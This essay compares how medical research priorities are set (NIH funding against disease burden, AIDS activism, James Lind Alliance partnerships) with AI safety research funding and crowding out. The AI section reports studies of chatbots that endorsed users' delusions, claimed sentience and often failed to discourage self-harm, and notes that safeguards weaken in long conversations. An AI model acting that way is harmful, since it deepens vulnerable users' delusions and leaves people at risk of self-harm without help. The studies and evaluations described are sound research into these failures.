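If lobbying mainly passed on information about need, NIH funding should match the harm that diseases do fairly well. In 1999, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe found that disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a measure of disease burden, explained 39% of the variation in funding among 29 conditions. The figure would be 100% if a formula could give each condition's exact funding from its burden, and 0% if knowing the burden didn't help at all.

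Later estimates are lower. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, put the figure at 29%. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found an average of about 13% over the years they examined.

| Study | Funding data | Diseases | Scale | Variation explained by DALYs |
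| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross, Anderson and Powe | 1996 | 29 | Logarithms | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 2006 | 29 | Logarithms | 33% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 2019 | 46 | Logarithms | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 13 years from 1996 to 2019 | 26, without HIV/AIDS | Plain percentages | About 13% on average |

The studies handled the numbers differently, so their figures of 39% and 13% don't show that the match between funding and burden weakened. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $17 million to $34 million counts as much as one from $1 billion to $2 billion, because both are doublings. With plain percentages, a few diseases with enormous budgets can dominate the result, so Carter and Gevorkian left out HIV/AIDS. When they included it, the link between funding and burden almost disappeared.

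Gillum and colleagues' results suggest that the method matters a great deal. For 1996 they used figures published in the 1999 study, but disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) explained no more than 23% of the variation in funding in any year. Their table of 29 conditions allows a more direct check. DALYs explained 33% of the variation in 2006 funding on a logarithmic scale, but less than 1% in plain dollars, or about 8% when AIDS is excluded.

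The NIH does moderately well at giving more money to more harmful diseases, a tendency that can reasonably be measured with logarithms. It does badly at directing most of its money to where most of the harm is, which plain percentages measure better. There is no sign of improvement on either measure, although an expert review requested by Congress recommended in 1998 that disease burden be given more weight.

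NIH funding per DALY is uneven across diseases. These amounts are in 2019 dollars, calculated from the data in Ballreich and colleagues' study.

| Disease | NIH funding per DALY, 2008 | NIH funding per DALY, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIV/AIDS | $6,439 | $7,312 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | $321 | $1,183 |
| Breast cancer | $724 | $505 |
| Liver cancer | $309 | $230 |
| Lung cancer | $57 | $100 |
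| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $24 | $22 |

Funding for HIV fell, but the harm the disease did in the United States fell faster, so its funding relative to that harm rose. A disease can therefore appear overfunded partly because its treatment has worked. Research on one disease may also help people with another. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV drugs helped lead to similar treatments for hepatitis C.

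Public attention seems to account for some of the mismatch. Gillum and colleagues counted newspaper articles and television reports about each condition and totaled the income of its charities. All three measures correlated with higher NIH funding. When they were combined with disease burden, only charity income still helped predict funding, and adding it to DALYs raised the share of variation explained from 33% to 41%. This is a correlation from a single year, and a charity may raise more money because scientists are making progress.

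Past funding predicts a disease's current funding much better than either burden or publicity does. Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease's funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in funding in 2019. Changes in burden hardly mattered. Drug use disorders rose from 3.5% to 5.5% of all DALYs lost in the United States, an increase of 58%, but their NIH funding grew by only 25%. The researchers suspect that scientists and officials who have spent their careers on a disease help to protect its budget. Myers found that switching topics would also be very hard for those scientists.

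### The Alzheimer's increase

Alzheimer's shows that a campaign can sometimes overcome that habit. Alzheimer's and other dementias accounted for 1.8% of DALYs lost in both 2008 and 2019, yet NIH funding for Alzheimer's more than quadrupled after adjusting for inflation.

According to Science (2018), the Alzheimer's Association began in the late 1990s to present the disease as a coming financial crisis, since an ageing population would need expensive care. Supporters in Congress founded a task force in 1999, and in 2011 Congress passed a law that required a national plan. The plan aimed to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025. Some researchers thought this goal unrealistic, but Ronald Petersen, who chaired the plan's advisory board, argued that a more modest one wouldn't inspire anybody.

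Congress at first refused to reserve a specific sum for Alzheimer's research. In the text accompanying its 2015 budget, it warned that naming an amount for any disease would set "a dangerous precedent" and could politicise the NIH's scientific reviews. A year later it reserved $936 million, and the sum reached $3.1 billion in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Curing Alzheimer's by Investing in Aging Research*.

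Advocates argued that Alzheimer's was underfunded, and it certainly was compared with AIDS. But Gillum and colleagues found that dementia funding in 2006 was almost exactly what the disease's burden predicted, exceeding it by about $18 million. The advocates' argument from forecasts was stronger, because about 14 million Americans might have Alzheimer's by 2050 and research on a treatment has to begin long before patients need it.

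The money gave scientists a strong incentive to mention Alzheimer's. In 2018 the National Institute on Aging funded most Alzheimer's proposals that reviewers ranked in the top 28%, but proposals on other subjects had to rank in the top 19%. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, told Science that nearly everyone he knew was "putting the words 'Alzheimer's disease' in their grants". Carter and Gevorkian describe some of the relabelled grants as barely related to the disease. The institute also offered a year of extra money to scientists in other fields who added an Alzheimer's component to their projects.

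Some scientists changed what they studied. Darren Baker had worked on cancer and on senescent cells, which accumulate with age. He gave mice with an Alzheimer's-like illness a drug that kills these cells, and the mice lost less of their memory. The result helped him win his first independent NIH grant and start a laboratory. From 2015 to 2017, 452 researchers won new grants for Alzheimer's and related dementias. Like Baker, 27% of them were winning their first independent NIH grant. Another 36% were established researchers who had never had NIH money for Alzheimer's.

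We can't tell from these percentages how many researchers moved into Alzheimer's research, because someone who only added a few words to an old proposal would also count as a newcomer. The range of ideas being studied is more informative. Most earlier work focused on two proteins, amyloid and tau, that build up in patients' brains. According to an official at the institute, other ideas had made up less than half of the NIH's Alzheimer's research a few years earlier. By 2018 they made up about 70% of basic research and more than 60% of the work on turning discoveries into treatments. Relabelled projects could explain some of that shift, but the institute had also asked for proposals on neglected ideas.

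The results for patients have fallen well short of the 2025 goal. Since 2021, regulators have approved three drugs that clear amyloid from the brain. They approved the first, aducanumab, because it reduced amyloid, without clear evidence that it helped patients. The other two, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed the disease by 27% and 35% in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *America has an Alzheimer’s problem. Can Trump fix it?* Both are expensive and can cause brain swelling. Stanford Magazine describes the effects on patients as modest.

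The funding increase probably deserves little credit or blame for these drugs. They all target amyloid, and companies were already testing such treatments when the large increases began in 2016. The newer ideas could take decades to produce a treatment, so it seems premature that the Federation of American Scientists called the reserved funding "a failed experiment" only about six years after the first large increase. The Federation wants the money to support research on ageing in general.

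Political support hasn't fully protected Alzheimer's research. BioCentury's *Alzheimer’s research pulled into political crossfire as NIH cuts accelerate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration disrupted Alzheimer's projects, among others, when it terminated NIH grants.

### Whether advocates enlarged the budget

Some people who worked in the system say that advocates mainly increased total research funding. In 2002 Richard Klausner, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, said that patient groups had enlarged the whole research budget "much more so than changing the distribution". Congress was then doubling the NIH's budget, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. While the budget was growing, Congress could give more to one disease without cutting another.

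Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, largely supports Klausner. She found that disease campaigns rarely took money from one another and did best when the NIH's budget was growing. But this doesn't show that the campaigns caused the growth, because a budget that grows for any reason makes it easier to satisfy every campaign. Hughes (2013), writing in *The disease olympics* when research budgets were shrinking, reported that advocacy was turning into a contest in which one disease's gain was another's loss.

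The period from 2008 to 2019 is a harder test of Klausner's claim because the NIH's budget grew by less than 5% after inflation. The amounts below, from Ballreich and colleagues, are in millions of 2019 dollars.

| | 2008 | 2019 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole NIH | 37,735 | 39,420 | +1,685 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 530 | 2,398 | +1,868 |
| Everything else | 37,205 | 37,022 | −183 |

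The increase for Alzheimer's was larger than the increase for the entire NIH. Funding for everything else fell by about 0.5%, and its share of the budget fell from 98.6% to 93.9%. HIV/AIDS lost $733 million, diabetes $291 million and breast cancer $226 million, while lung cancer gained $201 million. Nobody can say how much of any of these changes was due to the increase for Alzheimer's. HIV/AIDS, for example, had also lost its fixed 10% share of the NIH's budget.

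The transfer of effort may have been smaller than the table suggests, because a relabelled project counts as Alzheimer's research even if the scientist runs much the same experiments. Other fields could also have ended up with more money than they would otherwise have had, if the Alzheimer's campaign helped persuade Congress to spend more on the NIH. Congress raised the NIH's budget in 2016, after about a decade of stagnation, and first reserved a sum for Alzheimer's that same year. Bernard (2020), in *UPDATE ON NIH INCLUSION ACROSS THE LIFESPAN*, says that the National Institute on Aging's budget for other research grew as well.

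An earlier and much smaller increase did take money from elsewhere. Waters reports in *Obama Promises $156 Million to Alzheimer's* that the Obama administration planned to repurpose existing money for part of the Alzheimer's funding increase it announced in 2012.

On this evidence, Klausner's claim fits the years of doubling fairly well and the period from 2008 to 2019 badly. It also leaves out losses beyond the NIH. Kyle, Ridley and Zhang found that from 2007 to 2014, when the US government spent 10% more on an infectious or parasitic disease, other governments spent 2% to 3% less on it. The United States provided about half of the money for these diseases, so each extra American dollar would have reduced foreign spending by roughly 20 to 30 cents. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation, because the economists used changes in US funding that depended on which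 universities had representatives on congressional spending committees.

Other American programmes may have lost out as well. Best found that in competition for federal money, medical research won out over more controversial programmes, including those that redistribute money. Engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences also did worse than medicine. Porter attributed this partly to how Congress divides its spending committees and partly to the lack of comparable groups lobbying for the physical sciences.

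## How patients changed the content of medical studies, and whether AI safety has an equivalent

A patient group can win more research funding for its disease without gaining a say in how scientists use it. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists in the United States began to demand a say in how research was done. They argued with researchers about which patients drug trials should accept and what should count as proof that a drug works, and won several of these arguments.

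### What AIDS activists got right and wrong

*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a sociologist's history of these disputes, describes how people without scientific credentials taught themselves enough virology, immunology and statistics that researchers had to answer them. Many belonged to ACT UP, a group better known for its street protests.

Activists also challenged the rules for entering a trial. Researchers preferred to test drugs on similar patients, because a drug's effect is easier to see when little else varies. Activists argued that such trials reveal little about the people doctors actually treat. Black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the government's main network of trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28% and 11%. Trials also routinely refused anyone with raised liver enzymes, which excluded many people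 with haemophilia almost by accident. Jonathan Wadleigh, an activist with haemophilia, campaigned against that rule.

In October 1990 the New England Journal of Medicine published two articles by prominent researchers and statisticians that accepted much of the activists' case, including broader entry rules and a role for patients in planning trials. Few of the ideas were new, since cancer researchers already used many of them. David Byar, who co-wrote one of the articles, said that if AIDS researchers knew this approach, "they weren't using it". The activists mainly got known methods adopted, but they also noticed things experts had missed. The ethicist Robert Levine admitted he hadn't thought about the harm done by blanket exclusions until the activist Mark Harrington explained it to him.

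Activists also gained a formal role. In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH, and police arrested 82 of them. After a year-long campaign, 22 community representatives got regular seats on the trial network's committees, including the executive committee that decided which trials to fund. Protest was part of the reason, but researchers also had a practical interest in knowing what patients would accept. A trial needs volunteers who follow its rules, and patients who disliked a trial could leave it or get the drug elsewhere.

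The activists' worst mistake was probably to trust a laboratory test too much. Trials that measure survival can take years, so many activists wanted regulators to approve drugs based on a "surrogate marker", a measurement that stands in for survival. They favoured the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In 1990 a trial with 56 patients and no control group found that combining the drugs AZT and ddC raised CD4 counts sharply. Underground laboratories began making ddC, and one distributor estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking it by late 1991. That year an official advisory panel accepted CD4 counts as evidence for this class of drugs.

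The results of two large trials came out in 1993. In the European Concorde trial, people who started AZT before they had symptoms had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but about the same share were alive after three years (92%, against 93% of those who waited). Nearly a third of those assigned to wait started AZT early, which may have hidden a difference. In the other trial, 39% of patients taking AZT and ddC together became seriously ill or died, against 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone, differences that could easily be due to chance. Scientists, including Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, had made the same mistake. The Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split from ACT UP in New York, responded by calling for trials with thousands of patients. Activists in San Francisco still put quick access to drugs first.

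The people affected also disagreed about what research they wanted. Women in ACT UP's New York chapter attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical, partly because it seemed to put fetuses before their mothers. Several African-American women who were helping to run the trial denounced the protesters. The trial went ahead, and 8% of the babies whose mothers took AZT had HIV, compared with more than a quarter of those whose mothers took a placebo.

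Some activists eventually campaigned for research that would have been very hard to explain at a demonstration. In 1992 Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves of TAG read every AIDS grant the NIH had made and called for better-organised basic research on how HIV destroys the immune system. Senator Ted Kennedy used their report as the basis for an amendment that strengthened the office overseeing AIDS research across the NIH. Two years later the office's new director announced that he would move money from trials to basic research. Leading scientists were asking for the same thing, so TAG deserves only part of the credit. Still, these laypeople had come to support basic research after studying the subject for about five years, and because the drugs they had fought for were disappointing.

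### Ranking questions with clinicians

The James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* describes a way for patients to help set research priorities without learning virology, which most of them will never do. The Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose the unanswered questions that matter most to them.

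*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes how a partnership works. It begins with a survey asking people what they would like research to answer. An information specialist merges similar questions and removes any that a reliable review from the past three years has answered. The rest go to an online vote, usually open for a month or two, which produces a shortlist of up to 30. At a final workshop, patients, carers and clinicians rank the shortlist in small groups, change groups at least once, and rank it again. Facilitators add up the scores, and the whole workshop agrees on a top ten.

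Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, on conditions such as asthma, eczema and stroke, with random samples of trials that recruited in Britain over roughly the same period. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in those priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often wanted studies of exercise, psychological therapy, education and how services are run. An earlier study of knee arthritis also found that patients asked about physiotherapy and ways of coping while researchers mostly tested drugs.

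Companies test what they can sell, so the gap for non-commercial trials is more interesting, though the comparison probably exaggerates it. The register lists mainly clinical trials, and some questions about services may need other kinds of study. Drug trials are also easier to design. Patients and clinicians voted together, so the figures don't show what patients alone would have chosen.

Patients probably sometimes want things that researchers haven't thought of. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a group of British lung researchers, said that without the asthma partnership, nobody would have identified patients' enthusiasm for breathing exercises. A funder then paid for a trial of them. But listing patients' top ten priorities doesn't ensure that researchers will study them. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, a review of research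 on kidney dialysis, found that only about 20% of studies addressed any of patients' ten priorities, and that four of the ten got almost no attention.

The way funders choose topics may matter as much as their willingness to listen. Crowe and colleagues describe an analysis of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. Trials on topics proposed by researchers dealt mainly with drugs, cancer and heart disease, but the trials covered many more treatments and illnesses when government health departments chose the questions first and then invited proposals.

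### How AI safety compares

AI safety has no single group like the patients with a disease, and the comparison comes out differently for different threats.

| | Medicine | Chatbot harm to users | Extinction or loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone count the harm? | Yes, in deaths or DALYs | Partly, from case reports and companies' estimates | No, only estimate its probability |
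| Can anyone identify the people affected? | Yes, by diagnosis | Some of them | Everyone is exposed, but there are no past victims |
| Do they know something researchers don't? | Yes, such as what treatment is like and why people leave trials | Yes, and they may hold a record of every message | Not simply because they are exposed |
| Does expert review stand between pressure and grants? | For most NIH grants | Sometimes, but a company can assign staff without it | Sometimes, but large donors rely mostly on their own staff |
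| Who pays the advocates? | Members, donors and some drug companies | Some advocates work unpaid | A few rich donors and some AI companies |

Even for chatbots, it is hard to count the people harmed. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania includes people who would have been ill anyway. A support group can collect hundreds of reports without learning how many people had the same experience and never reported it.

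Because expert review isn't routine in AI safety, a donor moved by one family's story can pay for a study within weeks. The study may be badly designed, or it may be a good one that a committee would have taken a year to approve.

### Conversation logs as evidence

People harmed by chatbots are the closest equivalent to the AIDS activists, because they have evidence that outside researchers need. Much of it has come through the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal.

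The group ran an online form for people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their own or a relative's mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the reports, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and the people who filled in the form had chosen to report harm, so Morrin and colleagues treat the results as an early warning rather than evidence that chatbots caused the illnesses.

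Etienne Brisson, who heads the Human Line Project, co-wrote the study, but the group had already influenced its content by writing the form. The version for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions, at 46%. It may really be the most common, but relatives would probably have mentioned it less often if they hadn't been asked about it.

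Chat logs are better evidence than users' memories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of those cases. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations. They may keep people talking, or they may be more likely to come up when people talk for longer. Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm, it is hard to tell which behaviours are dangerous.

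Some of the same researchers then turned the logs into an evaluation, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and had another model score that reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. The original chatbots' replies scored 86% on these delusion-related behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 16%, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored about 70%.

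Newer models haven't necessarily improved by that much. The researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were bad, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, scored 50% on a second attempt. The effect of conversation length is more informative. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. Earlier tests for this problem mostly used short or invented conversations, which could easily miss such a change. The result also gives engineers a reason to study why a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, a technical problem that matters well beyond mental health.

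AI companies have far more logs than any support group, and Anthropic has already searched 1.5 million conversations for signs of harm. But a company usually can't see what happens to a user after the conversation. A family can match a log to a hospital admission or a lost job, and can give it to a university without the company's permission. Privacy limits how widely researchers can then share these logs. *DelusionEval* keeps its longer conversations private because identifying details could not be reliably removed, so other scientists can't repeat the most interesting part of the test.

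Users harmed by AI have less power over research than AIDS patients had. A drug company can't finish a trial if patients refuse to join, but an AI company can train and release its next model without help from anyone the previous model harmed. These users can sue and supply evidence, but that doesn't give them a place on the committee that decides which studies get funded.

### When nobody has been harmed yet

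Nobody has lived through human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so nobody can describe how it began or provide records of it. Smaller incidents have victims with useful knowledge. Hugging Face had evidence of the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI had connected its own alarm to the attack. But advocates who warn of extinction have to rely on argument, experiments and incidents like that one. TAG faced a similar difficulty when it turned to basic research. Gonsalves and Harrington wrote that activists' expertise on trials "came out of lived experience", and admitted that most activists could not claim such expertise in laboratory research.

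One reply is that people don't need special knowledge to deserve a say in research. *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health-care professionals for health research*, a review of medical studies, gives the argument that people who bear the burden of a disease have a right to help decide the direction of research on it. Everybody would bear the burden of extinction, so on this view everybody has a right to help decide what AI safety researchers study.

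This is a good argument about goals, because specialists have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for cheaper medicine, or whether losing jobs is worse than losing privacy. It is much weaker on methods, because being exposed to a danger doesn't help anyone judge whether a mathematical proof or a laboratory experiment is more likely to prevent it. The review also recommends involving patients for a practical reason, since doctors are more likely to use research that deals with real problems in care. This reason applies well to research on chatbot harm but poorly to research on extinction.

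Another question is who would speak for everybody. Even among AIDS activists, those who learned the science grew apart from those who hadn't. Epstein describes a San Francisco activist, Jason Heyman, who was told to leave the room when he raised alternative treatments at a meeting of community representatives. The gap is wider between a professional campaigner against extinction from AI and the average member of the public, who tends to worry more about jobs and misinformation.

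### Who pays the advocates

Drug companies have long given money to patient groups. In 1992 Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, gave $150,000 to Project Inform, a San Francisco group, for computer equipment. The Treatment Action Group (TAG) took a small donation and arranged for the company to give $1 million to community-based research. Peter Staley of TAG said he would take "money from the devil" if it saved lives. Opponents of AZT accused the groups of selling out.

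The evidence for that accusation is mixed. Project Inform defended drugs like AZT, but it was already doing so in 1991. TAG took the company's money and still concluded that nobody had shown that AZT helped people without symptoms, a conclusion that was bad for sales.

Money from AI companies raises a harder problem, because their interests overlap less with those of the people they might harm. A drug company and a patient both want the drug to work. An AI company also wants its product to be safe, but it loses money if research shows that it should delay a release. AI companies and their leaders fund both sides of the fight over regulation, Anthropic through Public First Action and OpenAI's president through Leading the Future. Their donations are much larger than Burroughs Wellcome's, but the money goes to election campaigns, so it may have little effect on which studies researchers run.

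Grants to researchers are closer to the medical case. Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, who co-wrote the study of 185 reports, declare that OpenAI has funded other mental health research of theirs. OpenAI had no part in this study, and the results are unfavorable to ChatGPT, which appeared in 68% of the reports. Brisson declares no payment for running the Human Line Project. Most advocates who warn of extinction depend instead on a few donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, though that may change if employees of AI companies start giving away their shares. To address such conflicts, the James Lind Alliance doesn't let its partnerships accept commercial funding, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

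### Letting the public set priorities for AI research

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The participants chose how a model should behave, not what researchers should find out. Surveys that rank the public's fears don't produce research questions either, because a worry such as "job loss" is not yet a question a study could answer.

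The James Lind Alliance's method could fill that gap, and chatbot harm would be the easiest place to start. Users, parents, teachers and therapists could submit questions, such as whether break reminders reduce dependence or whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss some beliefs. Therapists would take the clinicians' role, because they see the harm and know some of the research. It is less clear who would take that role for loss of control, though security engineers who have dealt with rogue agents might come closest.

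Removing already answered questions would be harder in AI safety than in medicine. A three-year-old review of an eczema cream is probably still accurate, but a chatbot review that old describes models hardly anyone uses. The partnership would have to decide each time whether an old result still applied.

An open survey would also produce few questions about what a training method guarantees, because few people know there is anything to ask. Researchers could submit such questions themselves, but they would then have to persuade the parents and teachers at a workshop to rank the questions above a study of teenagers' sleep. This might be possible, since AIDS activists came to support basic research, but those activists had years to study the subject, and a workshop lasts a day or two.

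## Whether easily explained threats take effort from harder problems

If parents and teachers rank a study of teenagers' sleep above a question about training methods, the people who study training methods lose only when the sleep study takes money, staff or computing power that would otherwise have gone to them. Economists call this crowding out. People who argue about it often misunderstand each other, because a topic's share of the field's effort can shrink while the amount of work on it grows.

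### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose the field has 100 units of effort, measured in money or researchers' time. Easily explained topics take 40 units and harder problems get 60. Public attention then brings in donors and recruits, which raises the total to 150 units and the share going to easily explained topics to 55%. Harder problems now get 45% of the total, or 67.5 units, which is a smaller share than before but a larger amount.

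To find how much the total must grow to prevent an absolute loss, let s be the accessible share before the change, s′ the share afterwards, and g the growth of the total. Harder problems keep at least what they had if:

(1 + g)(1 − s′) ≥ 1 − s

Rearranging gives:

g ≥ (s′ − s) / (1 − s′)

In the example this is 0.15 / 0.45, or about 33%.

| | Total | Accessible share | Accessible topics | Harder problems |
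| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Total grows by 20% | 120 | 55% | 66 | 54 |
| Total grows by 33% | 133.3 | 55% | 73.3 | 60 |
| Total grows by 50% | 150 | 55% | 82.5 | 67.5 |

The total has to grow much more when accessible topics already dominate. If their share rises by the same 15 points, but from 75% to 90%, the total has to grow by 150% to keep the amount of work on other topics from falling.

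Harder problems can receive more effort than before and still receive less than they would have without public attention, because the field might have grown anyway. If better AI models alone had raised the total to 130 and left the accessible share at 40%, harder problems would have received 78. The 67.5 they get in the example is more than the 60 they had before, but 10.5 less than the 78. Researchers can in principle measure the 60 and the 67.5, but they can only estimate the 78.

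Money may also be the wrong thing to count, because the number of projects depends on mentors too. In simple terms:

projects = the smaller of (money ÷ cost per project) and (mentors × projects per mentor)

Suppose research on harder problems has a budget of $6 million, each project costs $500,000, and four mentors can each supervise three projects. The budget and the mentors' time each allow 12 projects. Public attention then raises the budget to $6.75 million, but one mentor leaves to run a programme on chatbots and children. The remaining three can supervise only nine projects, so the number of projects falls by a quarter even though the budget has grown by an eighth.

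Easily explained threats can also take computing power from harder problems inside an AI company. Chips being used to test a new model for weapons knowledge can't also run a long experiment on how training shapes a model's aims. Companies can withdraw computing power for other reasons too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, and there is no sign that public pressure played a part.

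### What the field's records show

A dataset compiled in 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, new organisations and influential papers. Its compiler also counted papers on each topic by searching titles and abstracts for set phrases. These figures allow a rough test of the model.

Governance research, which studies the laws and company rules that should apply to AI, is easier for politicians to follow than most technical work. Grants for it grew about 26-fold from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022, then by 79% to $18.4 million in 2023. ChatGPT does not explain the growth up to 2022, because donors made almost all of that year's grants before OpenAI released it on 30 November and public interest surged.

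Those figures also leave out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That grant was larger than the recorded governance totals for 2018 and 2020 to 2023 combined. Public interest may have helped raise the 2023 figure, but it can't explain why donors first took up the subject.

Interpretability is a reasonable stand-in for harder problems. The idea of looking inside a model is easy to grasp, but understanding which experiments matter and why takes technical study. The number of interpretability papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The table compares these papers with a separate count of AI safety papers in general.

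| Year | AI safety papers | Interpretability papers | Interpretability as a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 20% |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 19% |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 14% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 12% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 17% |

The percentages are approximate because the two counts come from different searches, and some interpretability papers may not appear in the general count. Still, the pattern is similar to the first example. Interpretability's share fell as the field expanded after ChatGPT, but the number of interpretability papers rose every year. Between 2021 and 2024, the field had to grow by about 68% to offset the fall in interpretability's share, and it grew by more than 500%.

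The dataset lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability over the whole period, which could not have paid for hundreds of papers a year. AI companies and universities presumably paid for most of them, and some of the money came from grants for an organisation's general work. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, also raised $50 million from investors in one round. A shortage of grants for a hard topic is therefore poor evidence that it lacks funding.

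Evaluations look more like a case of public concern attracting money. The dataset lists no grants specifically for them before 2024, then about $97 million, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of that came from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. However, the compiler counted the full budgets of some government programmes as evaluation funding. Canada's entry is a five-year budget for its whole AI safety institute, and Canada has also paid for research on misalignment. The rise in government money for evaluations also doesn't show that theory lost funding, since these governments had spent very little on AI safety before.

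Some of the new public money went to theoretical work that few voters would have thought to ask for. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put about $74 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to produce mathematical guarantees about AI systems.

The dataset has serious gaps. The largest is that it leaves out what AI companies spend on their researchers' salaries and computing power. If a company moved 50 people from interpretability to child safety after a lawsuit, the dataset would not show it. The dataset also mixes money that funders have paid out with budgets governments have only announced.

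The dataset also misses a lot of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The dataset lists only about $335 million in individual grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, about $184 million less than Coefficient alone committed in 2024 and 2025. These figures make the compiler's conclusion that governments have overtaken philanthropists look doubtful.

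Work on foundations and strategy, which includes the oldest and most abstract research, fell from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% from 2024 onwards, but the total number of events, excluding grants, rose from nine to 82 between those periods. The number of events on foundations and strategy therefore went from about six in nine years to about five in two and a half. Even this comparison can't show whether the amount of abstract work rose or fell, because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly.

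### MIRI turns to the public

The best evidence that easily explained threats take effort from harder problems comes from one organisation, MIRI, which by 2024 had put public communication and policy ahead of its mathematical research.

MIRI (2024) gave two main reasons for the new strategy it announced that January. It had become more pessimistic about researchers solving the technical problem in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings of extinction than it expected. In March 2023, TIME published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to training the largest models, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who attended, would not have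 predicted such interest at the start of the year.

Public attention therefore directly influenced MIRI's plans, by MIRI's own account. But it can't have caused MIRI's pessimism, which came first. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI says it started to scale back its research in late 2020 and 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT. Without the new interest in AI, it might have tried another line of research or continued to shrink. The public's response made communication look like a better use of its remaining staff and money.

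MIRI's budget didn't grow to make room for the new work. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, so any increase in the share for communication and policy leaves less money for everything else. The communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more by late April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. In June, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which did its most abstract research.

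Abram Demski, a member of that team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the decision, then on grant applications and looking for a job. More than a month after leaving, he had no funding and was inviting readers to support him on Patreon. In a discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone trying to find the researchers a new home reported that a network set up for several of them had won only small grants. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote there that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad the work existed.

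One MIRI employee added a dissent from the new priorities to the January announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. The employee wanted more technical work that could persuade governments' scientific advisers and support safety standards, instead of philosophical arguments for the public. This approach would also have responded to the new political interest, and it would have kept more of the researchers.

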